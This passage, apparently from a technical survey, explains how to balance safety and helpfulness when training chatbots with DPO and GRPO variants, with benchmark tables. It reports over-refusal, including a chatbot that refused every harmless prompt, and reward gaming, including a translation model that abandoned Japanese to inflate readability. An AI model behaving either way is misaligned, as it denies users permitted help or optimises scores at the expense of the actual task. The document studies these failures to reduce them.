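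A developer can reduce this ambiguity by writing pairs of replies that differ in only one quality. To teach true reasons, for example, the developer could have both replies decline the Photoshop request and suggest the same free editor, but have one cite piracy and the other the risk of viruses. *Alignment-weighted DPO* instead changes the loss, weighting parts of a reply differently so that training concentrates on the most problematic ones.

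Keeping helpfulness and safety in separate sets of pairs creates another shortcut. According to *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), models trained on such a mixture often learn from the safety pairs to give stock refusals that contain little information. These refusals easily satisfy the safety pairs, and the helpfulness pairs may never rank a good answer above one.

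### Adding a second signal to the loss

Several variants of DPO use a separate safety signal alongside the helpfulness preference. Their losses are easier to compare if *G* stands for the gap that DPO tries to widen:

$$G = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(*G*), where *y_w* is the preferred reply and *y_l* the other one.

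Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), a method from 2023, builds a weighted sum into this loss. For two aims, the developer gives helpfulness a weight *a* and safety a weight 1 − *a*, and first trains a reward model, *r_s*, for safety. DPO can express the total reward through the chatbot's probabilities. Subtracting the safety part leaves the helpfulness part, which is what the labellers compared:

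$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{a}\Big(G - (1-a)\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\right)$$

Suppose labellers found the download link more helpful than a refusal, but the link's safety score is 3 points lower. With equal weights, the loss on that pair starts at 0.05 instead of 0.69, so it barely pushes the model towards the link. If the more helpful reply were 3 points safer, the loss would start at 3.05 and push the model strongly towards that reply. MODPO keeps the main weakness of a weighted sum, which is that enough helpfulness can outweigh a lack of safety.

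Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO), from 2024, needs only a safe or unsafe label for each reply. It sets a target for the gap and penalises the squared distance from it. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is:

$$\big(G - t(s_w, s_l)\big)^2$$

Here *y_w* is the more helpful reply, *s_w* and *s_l* are the two safety labels, and *t* is the target. The target is largest if the more helpful reply is safe and the other is unsafe, and smaller but still positive if both are safe. It is negative if the more helpful reply is unsafe, which trains the model to prefer the other reply. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss stops widening the gap between the two replies once it reaches the target.

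SafeDPO changes the pairs before training. If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the developer swaps them. If both are unsafe, the developer discards the pair. The loss then adds a margin, Δ:

$$-\log \sigma\big(G - \Delta(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

The label *h* is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, so the margin applies only when a safe reply is beating an unsafe one. These are the replies that each method prefers:

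| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | DPO on helpfulness | BFPO | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | More helpful | More helpful | More helpful |
| Safe | Unsafe | More helpful | More helpful, by a wider gap | More helpful, with a margin |
| Unsafe | Safe | More helpful | Less helpful | Less helpful, with a margin |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | More helpful | Less helpful | Pair discarded |

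The margin restores a little of the missing information about size. With Δ at 10, a pair of safe and unsafe replies affects training about twice as strongly at the start as a pair of safe ones, and its effect stays strong until the gap approaches 10. But Kim and colleagues found that the model became very safe even with no margin, so most of the safety gain came from the swapping. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

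SafeDPO's safety labels do not distinguish a needless refusal from a good answer, because both are safe. The loss discourages over-refusal only when the data contains a pair of safe replies in which the answer is preferred to the refusal. A labelling error can encourage over-refusal. If someone marks a harmless answer about killing a computer process as unsafe, SafeDPO swaps the preference and treats the refusal as the better reply.

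Other methods need extra models or an extra training stage. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two, C-DPO and CAN, that use separate reward and cost models to construct the pairs. A third, SACPO, trains the chatbot on helpfulness first and then on safety.

### How much over-refusal the extra safety costs

Kim and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs that had separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They compared them with published SACPO models on XSTest, using all 250 of its harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-5.1 judged the replies, and both full and partial refusals of harmless prompts counted as over-refusal:

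| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that prefer an unsafe reply | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs that rewarded unsafe replies helped only a little. SafeDPO instead reverses the preference in many of those pairs, which gives the model more training examples in which a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one.

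In whole numbers, P-SACPO gave 31 unsafe replies and refused 3 harmless prompts, whereas SafeDPO gave no unsafe replies and refused 31 harmless prompts. Accepting 28 more needless refusals to avoid 31 unsafe replies is worthwhile when the requests are dangerous, but not when the potential harm is minor.

Kim and colleagues also asked five people to judge replies to 100 questions from the safety dataset. The raters scored SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about the same on safety (0.943 and 0.932) and helpfulness (0.499 and 0.497), although SafeDPO doesn't use the reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning that Safe RLHF needs. The model both methods started from was rated less safe (0.43) but more helpful (0.868).

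Later methods change how strongly each pair affects the model. Nguyen and colleagues show that SafeDPO belongs to a larger family of losses, which they call BSO. Their preferred version puts more weight on pairs where the model hasn't yet learned to favor the safe reply over the unsafe one. On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, it improved both helpfulness and safety over SafeDPO, though the main comparison didn't measure over-refusal. In the smaller model, safety peaked at a penalty of 30 and fell at 40 and above.

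In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) give each category of harm its own margin, which adjusts during training. They argue that a single margin can produce a model that is safe on average but unsafe in a few categories. Separate margins are also consistent with the earlier point that requests about a wifi password and a weapon need different penalties.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, address over-refusal more directly. DPO widens the gap between two replies, but it can do so while making the better reply less likely, provided that the worse reply becomes less likely even faster. They observed this with both DPO and SafeDPO. The lost probability has to go to replies outside the pair, which may include refusals that nobody wanted. Their loss, Suan, adds a second term to prevent this:

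$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term becomes small once the chatbot itself favours the better reply, so pairs it already gets right have little further effect on training. The constant τ makes this happen sooner, whereas SafeDPO's margin delays it. The second term penalises any increase or decrease in the probability of either reply.

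Cherednichenko and Klypa tested eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Suan and DPO used pairs in which a safe reply beat an unsafe one, so their safety information came from the pairs alone. These are averages across the eight models. OR-Bench is another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Method | Unsafe replies (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) |
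|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Like BFPO, the earlier method IPO aims for a fixed gap. Suan refused about as few harmless prompts as IPO and gave fewer than half as many unsafe replies. But it gave more than twice as many unsafe replies as DPO or SafeDPO, so it is a better compromise for some uses but the wrong choice where unsafe replies would do serious harm. The comparison also favours Suan somewhat, because its developers tuned it on XSTest, AlpacaEval and one of the safety tests, while the other methods kept their published settings.

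SafeDPO refused more harmless prompts than safety-trained DPO in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but fewer in Cherednichenko and Klypa's. The two teams built their preference pairs differently and trained different models, and these differences evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

### The reward model that taught refusal of everything

OpenAI had a much worse imbalance in its data when it trained a chatbot on human feedback to compare with one trained on rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues turned annotators' ratings of replies into comparisons for a reward model. After the first PPO run, the chatbot got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

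The annotators' instructions called for varied replies but didn't specify how often a harmless prompt should have a refusal marked as bad. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The prompt set contained equal numbers of harmless prompts and prompts that called for a hard refusal, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. PPO could then raise the chatbot's reward by training it to refuse everything, since refusals also scored well on harmful prompts.

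Safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% didn't correct the error, probably because it contained no unsafe requests, so annotators had little reason to compare an answer with a refusal. A large set of helpfulness pairs can teach a model to prefer better answers without teaching it to prefer answering to refusing.

To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt in the safety set with a refusal from a list of about 50 they wrote. The next chatbot no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts in the human evaluation.

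The same gap in the data could cause trouble under DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. The problem would be harder to catch because DPO has no separate reward model whose scores for answers and refusals the developer could compare before training the chatbot. A simple substitute is to count how often refusals appear as the better reply and how often they appear as the worse one.

If the preferred replies to harmful prompts are refusals that give a reason and an alternative, but the rejected refusals of harmless prompts are all short stock phrases, the model may learn that only short refusals are bad. The developer should include some polite, well-explained refusals among the rejected replies to harmless prompts.

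### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Even balanced data may do little if the harmless prompts are too easy. A model can learn to answer questions about hurricanes and refuse questions about killing without learning that killing a computer process is harmless. *FalseReject* (2025) is one attempt to fix this. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it adds prompts that merely look toxic and pairs them with safe answers that don't refuse.

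Lu and colleagues tested this kind of addition and found that it helped unevenly. They first trained three models to imitate 20,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones that looked similar. The researchers say this happened because an update that makes refusal more likely on one prompt also makes it more likely on any other prompt that affects the model's weights in a similar way. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had very similar effects on the weights, and ordinary training did not separate them.

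Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before the model learns to refuse. This stage compares prompts instead of replies, using 250 harmless prompts that look toxic and 500 harmful ones. At a layer about halfway through the model, training pulls together the internal representations of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, most strongly in the hardest cases. The later layers stay fixed. The model then goes through the same refusal training as before.

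The table shows the share of harmless prompts answered on OR-Bench, followed by the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply:

| Model | Refusal training alone | With lookalike prompts added | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72%, 72% | 69%, 77% | 83%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34%, 95% | 53%, 95% | 71%, 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59%, 93% | 59%, 91% | 85%, 91% |

Using the lookalike prompts for contrastive refinement helped all three models on this test, while adding them to the ordinary training data helped only the middle one. But refinement also reduced quality. For the two larger models, GPT-4o-mini rated the refined model's replies better than those of the model with refusal training alone in only about 46% of comparisons. Llama's score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

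Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones much more closely. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts before it was trained on refusals alone, and all of them afterward.

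Xue and colleagues then used 248 of the rewritten prompts, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. They compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. These are the averages for the Llama 3 model over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 83.4% |
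| Imitation, 22,000 ordinary prompts | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Imitation, 248 matched prompts | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary prompts | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched prompts | 16.2% | 13.3% |

In imitation training, the matched prompts reduced over-refusal by about two-thirds with roughly a ninetieth as many examples. The researchers write that the resulting refusal rate was lower than the untrained model's, but their figures show it was more than four times as high. In reinforcement learning, the matched prompts halved over-refusal, but the model failed to refuse nearly five times as many harmful prompts. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a vague reply to a harmless prompt would have counted as an answer.

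The match has to be close. When GPT-4o dropped one detail from each rewritten prompt before training, the trained model's refusal rate on Koala, a set of everyday requests, rose from 21% to 55%. It rose to 60% when GPT-4o could drop several details. The trained model was slightly safer in both cases.

Neither team trained on preference pairs, but a developer could easily build them from the matched prompts. Each pair would contain an explained refusal and a set of instructions, with the refusal preferred for the theft from the filing cabinet and the instructions preferred for the legal version. Both prompts mention the filing cabinet and ask for steps, so the model can't use either detail to decide which reply is better and has to rely on whether the user is asking how to steal.

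## Using several rewards in one reinforcement-learning update

With GRPO, unlike DPO, a developer has to turn each response's scores into a single advantage. Whatever rule the developer uses to combine the scores, this calculation can change how much influence each aim has, or even cancel an aim.

### Summing before normalising

The usual method is to add the scores first. If response *j* gets a score *s* on each of *n* rewards, and the model has sampled *G* responses to the prompt, then:

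$$r_j = s_{1,j} + \dots + s_{n,j} \qquad\qquad A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a refusal of the Photoshop request earns 1 point for a true reason and 1 point for a usable alternative, and the model samples two responses. If one is a bare refusal and the other gives a true reason, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better refusal also offers a usable alternative, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation are then both 1, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. The model gets no stronger push towards a refusal with both a reason and an alternative than towards one with only a reason.

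Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew attention to this loss of information. With two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, there are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO produces only two patterns of advantages. (Their figures are −0.71 and +0.71 because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

Graders that give scores between 0 and 1 don't avoid the problem. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image-captioning models at Apple, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to responses with the same total score. A refusal that scores 0.8 for its reason and 0.2 for its alternative is therefore treated the same as one with those scores reversed. This does no harm if the developer values the reason and the alternative equally and the graders use their scales in the same way, but graders often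 use them differently.

### How one reward drowns another

When rewards are summed, as with a plain average, the reward that varies most between responses has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward that varies less has very little effect on training.

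Explanation quality is likely to be the narrow one when every sampled response refuses, because the refusals tend to resemble one another. Here are four invented refusals, scored by an explanation grader and by a reward model that likes a warm tone:

| Refusal | Explanation | Tone | Total | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reason, warm | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | +1.1 | +2 |
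| Vague reason, warm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.9 | 0 |
| True reason, cold | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Vague reason, cold | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −2 |

Summing the scores first makes training reinforce the warm refusal with a vague reason almost as strongly as the best refusal. It also makes training discourage the cold refusal with a true reason almost as strongly as the worst refusal.

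Ichihara and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other, which varied more, measured readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it had stopped using Japanese characters and paraphrased the English, which earned 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's translations above the original model's in only 36% of comparisons, but in 69% when the researchers normalised each reward separately.

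### GDPO

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, builds on the same idea. For each batch of prompts, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of responses to each prompt, and each reward scores every response.
2. For each reward, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It adds the results, multiplied by any weights the developer has chosen.
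4. It normalises these sums again across the whole batch, so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

In symbols, where *k* stands for one reward:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{s_{k,j} - \text{mean}(s_{k,1}, \dots, s_{k,G})}{\text{std}(s_{k,1}, \dots, s_{k,G})} \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j} \qquad \hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

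In the Photoshop example, the refusal that gives only a reason now has an advantage of 1 before the last step, and the one that also offers an alternative has an advantage of 2.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. None of the experiments involved refusals. These are some of the results, where AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems and the length limit was 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words):

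| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

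GDPO beat GRPO on both aims in each of these comparisons. In programming, which used three rewards, code from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

The team also tried keeping the sum and removing only the division by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues had done to make a model follow confidence targets. On the tool-use task, the resulting model never used the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward had probably outweighed the format reward. Removing the division preserves the size of a penalty, but it doesn't balance rewards on different scales.

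Like GRPO, GDPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for unsafe answers, because it divides each reward by that reward's own spread. To make safety count for more, the developer has to raise the weight on the whole safety reward instead.

Adjusting the weights does not always balance the rewards. In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. Both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Awarding the length point only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

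A refusal is also easier to learn than a useful alternative. The result therefore supports rewarding an explanation or an alternative only when the refusal is correct, as Abstain-R1 does for clarifications.

### When separate normalisation backfires

A grader's scores can differ slightly because the responses differ slightly in quality, or because the scores vary at random. GDPO treats both cases alike. If four explanations score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last has an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. When all the refusals are equally well explained, the explanation reward therefore adds noise that affects the update as much as any other reward does. A developer could guard against this by scoring the same response several times to measure the grader's random variation, then ignoring any spread no larger than that.

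Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take the view that a wide spread indicates a stronger signal. Their method, developed at Alibaba, normalises each reward separately and then weights it by its spread. But multiplying by the spread undoes the division, so the result is the ordinary sum with a different denominator:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sum_k w_k \, \text{std}(s_{k,1}, \dots, s_{k,G})}$$

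Here *r* is the weighted total, so within one prompt DVAO ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum. It would still rank the warm, vague refusal above the cold, true one. The new denominator makes updates smaller when rewards conflict, which should make training steadier.

Their comparison is the most damaging evidence against GDPO. They trained two Qwen3 base models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit:

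| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Within length limit, 4B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Within length limit, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Rewards summed first | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

Training with GDPO led both models to write short answers and made them much worse at mathematics. Normalising each reward separately can't be the whole cause, because on its own it did about as well as summing the rewards. Beyond that, GDPO mainly adds normalisation across the batch, which Liu and colleagues had found made training more stable. The two teams used different models and settings, and their results differ too much to predict how GDPO would perform on a new task.

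*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, also reports that four variants of GDPO failed. One ran out of memory, which isn't evidence against the method. The report attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to each reward diluting the others. The resulting advice is to keep correctness dominant and make secondary rewards conditional on it, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding about length. For refusals, this would mean never giving tone as much influence as safety just because both have a grader.

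Another method, *CorrGRPO* (2026), adjusts the normalisation for correlations between rewards. It can be used with GDPO, but the combination may not always be better.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

All of these methods still produce one number per response, so opposing rewards can cancel. Suppose the model samples two refusals of a harmful request, each scoring 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and two full answers with those scores reversed. Every total is 1, so GRPO makes no update. GDPO with equal weights makes none either, because each response's two advantages are +1 and −1. Liu and colleagues use a similar case, with three responses that all total 1, as an example of information that GDPO preserves, but the normalised rewards there are also exact opposites and add up to zero.

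In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly. They argue that conflicting aims compete within each update, so the resulting model does less well on every aim than it could.

Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward, plus one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To save memory, the policies share one language model, and each has its own short learned prefix. When the model writes, it runs every policy at once and combines their logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

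$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

A token becomes more likely if the positive policies favour it and less likely if the negative one does. The developer can change the weights α after training, for example to make the same model more cautious for a particular group of users.

Liang and colleagues included a test on helpfulness and safety, which makes it more relevant to refusals than the original GDPO experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 3B and measured the average scores on three sets of prompts:

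| Method | Alpaca: useful, harmless | HH-RLHF: useful, harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: useful, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.03, 3.49 | 3.03, 4.03 | 4.79, 6.34 |
| Product | 3.02, 3.48 | 3.02, 4.03 | 4.79, 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95, 3.44 | 3.03, 4.02 | 4.79, 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17, 3.65 | 3.14, 4.15 | 4.86, 6.36 |

GDPO did no better than adding the scores, and did slightly worse on Alpaca. But on tool use, the same team found that models trained with GDPO got the format right 93.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for models trained on the added scores. GDPO may help mainly when the rewards have very different ranges or are simple pass-or-fail checks.

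PRISM's lead is consistent but small, and the scores seem to come from the reward models used in training. The comparison leaves out the untrained model and doesn't count refusals, so it doesn't show whether PRISM reduced over-refusal.

PRISM does not remove the conflict completely either. The negative policy changes only its own prefix, but every positive policy also updates the shared model, so a safety update can still disturb what the model learned from a helpfulness update. The method also needs more computation, because using two rewards requires running three policies for every token. This hardly slowed the replies in the team's tests, because the hardware ran the policies in parallel.

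### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

GRPO normally applies a response's advantage to every token in it. If the model reasons well and then gives a poor answer, training discourages the reasoning along with the answer. Working out which part of a response deserves the reward is called credit assignment.

SEAR, the method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewards a model's reasoning and its final answer for opposite qualities. On harmful prompts, the final answer gets a higher reward for being safe, and the reasoning gets a higher reward for being harmful, up to a cap of 0.3. Kim and Kumar think models refuse too much because their reasoning merely justifies a decision they have already made. A model that has explored what a harmful answer would involve should be better at recognising when a prompt isn't asking for one.

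The first method added the answer-safety reward to the reasoning reward and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. Once all the answers to a prompt are safe, their safety scores no longer vary, so only the reasoning reward can affect the advantage. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, and the model's answers to those prompts became less helpful.

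Next, the researchers skipped any response whose answer already had the top safety score. This stopped the runaway growth but made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of the intended effect. In the starting model, harmful reasoning usually led to harmful answers, so training for safe answers also discouraged harmful reasoning.

The version that worked calculates two advantages for each response to a harmful prompt. One is based on how the reasoning compares with the other samples' reasoning, and it updates only the reasoning tokens. The other is calculated the same way from the answers and updates only the answer tokens. The model then learned to explore harmful ideas moderately and still finish with a safe answer.

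The comparison models include TARS, which gives each response one reward, for safety or for helpfulness depending on the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, the paper TARS comes from, reports that training on harmful prompts alone raised the reward to almost 1, but the reasoning shrank and the model refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts restored the reasoning, and including ambiguous ones reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

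SEAR starts from the lightly trained model that TARS uses before reinforcement learning. The score in this table combines the share of jailbreak attacks the model resisted with the share of harmless but alarming prompts it answered:

| Training | Parameters | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only, as in TARS | 1.5 billion | 0.892 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 1.5 billion | 0.910 |
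| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 1.5 billion | 0.930 |
| TARS | 7 billion | 0.909 |

SEAR did better than a TARS model more than four times its size. However, the combined score is a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results. A model that resisted every attack and answered 80% of harmless prompts would score 0.906, slightly more than one that managed 90% on both. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71. A gain of 0.02 could therefore come from safety, compliance or a less even balance between them.

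SEAR also gave safer answers when attackers wrote the start of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on answers alone.

Whether developers should reward unsafe reasoning at all is an open question. The reasoning can contain the instructions that the answer withholds, which is dangerous if users can read it or an attacker cuts the response short. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration may work better than following the most harmful path. They didn't train a version with separate rewards that favoured careful reasoning about possible intentions, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the harmful content.

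The separation could be useful even without that feature. A developer could apply the explanation reward only to the sentences that explain, and the redirection reward only to the alternative, so that a good alternative wouldn't also reinforce a false reason or a wrong decision to refuse. SEAR doesn't do this. Its reward scores answers to harmful prompts only for safety, so a bare refusal gets the same reward as a helpful one.

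### How harmful prompts interfere with harmless ones

Even with better advantages, training on one kind of prompt can worsen responses to another. Lu and colleagues found that teaching a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why this happens even when the training data contains correct answers to these harmless prompts.

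They examined gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. Harmful prompts had very similar gradients, presumably because refusals repeat the same phrases, so their effects added up along a few directions. To see what this does to a harmless prompt, let *m* be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. After a small update on harmful prompts with learning rate η, *m* changes by about:

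$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, \big( g_{\text{refuse}} \cdot g_{\text{harmful}} - g_{\text{help}} \cdot g_{\text{harmful}} \big)$$

Here *g*_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two gradients would train the model to refuse the harmless prompt or to answer it. For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, *g*_harmful matched the refusal gradient more closely than the answer gradient. The difference is then positive, so each update on harmful prompts makes a wrong refusal more likely.

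The proposed remedy, GOAL, finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful prompts' gradients. During training, it removes the part of each harmless lookalike's gradient that lies along those directions. If a gradient has a component of 3 along a refusal direction and 4 at right angles to it, only the 4 remains. GOAL doesn't change the harmful prompts' gradients, because weakening them could make the model less safe. Harmful prompts therefore still push the model towards refusal, but the lookalikes no longer add to that push. GOAL also separates the model's internal representations of harmful and lookalike prompts, much as contrastive refinement does.

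The training set contained 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. CoCoNot was not a source of training prompts, and the last column comes from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Training | Answered (XSTest) | Answered (OR-Bench-Hard) | Answered (CoCoNot) | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 80.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 96% |
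| Ordinary training on the same kinds of data | 89.8% | 66.0% | 88.1% | 96% |
| Contrastive refinement | 90.7% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 94% |
| Gradient removal only | 92.0% | 72.0% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Separate representations only | 90.7% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 96% |
| GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 90.2% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. On OR-Bench-Hard, ordinary training that included lookalikes gained almost 40 percentage points, and GOAL added another 11. The results for Gemma 7B are stronger evidence of interference. Ordinary training reduced the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts it answered from 62.3% to 58.1%, even though the training set included correct answers to similar prompts. Gradient removal alone raised the share to 66.0%, and the full method raised it to 70.1%.

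Chen and colleagues trained these models to imitate example answers and didn't use reinforcement learning, but the same interference probably occurs in GRPO, which also applies updates from harmful and harmless prompts to shared weights. GOAL may be harder to apply in reinforcement learning because it calculates its refusal directions once, before training, from fixed refusals, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, which change as it learns. A developer might have to recalculate the directions repeatedly, computing a separate gradient for every harmful example each time.

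## Testing the graders and the trained model

The model learns from the graders' scores, however the developer combines them. If the combined reward ranks a bad refusal above a good one, training will produce more bad refusals. Developers can find many of these errors before training, when they can fix one by editing a grader's prompt instead of repeating a training run.

### Checking the reward before training

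The simplest check uses pairs of replies whose correct order the developer already knows, as Mu and colleagues did for OpenAI's rule-based rewards. Each pair can target one likely fault:

| Request | Should score higher | Should score lower | Likely fault if the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked Photoshop | Refusal that cites piracy and explains how to start with a free editor | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | The graders give no credit for alternatives |
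| Cracked Photoshop | Bare refusal | Polite refusal that goes on to name piracy sites | The safety grader judges only the opening |
| Cracked Photoshop | Refusal with one usable alternative | Refusal with six vague alternatives | The helpfulness grader counts suggestions |
| Frozen process | Plain instructions | Warm refusal with a reason and an alternative | Needless refusals earn the bonus for good ones |
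| Frozen process | Short correct answer | Long account of what a process is, with no instructions | The refusal grader looks for stock phrases |

The developer should compare the final combined rewards, because individually correct graders can produce the wrong ranking once the developer weights or multiplies their scores. Counting errors on harmful and harmless requests separately also helps, since OpenAI's smallest grader made most of its ranking errors on requests that the model should answer. A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence, because a reward that ranks 100 pairs correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 3%.

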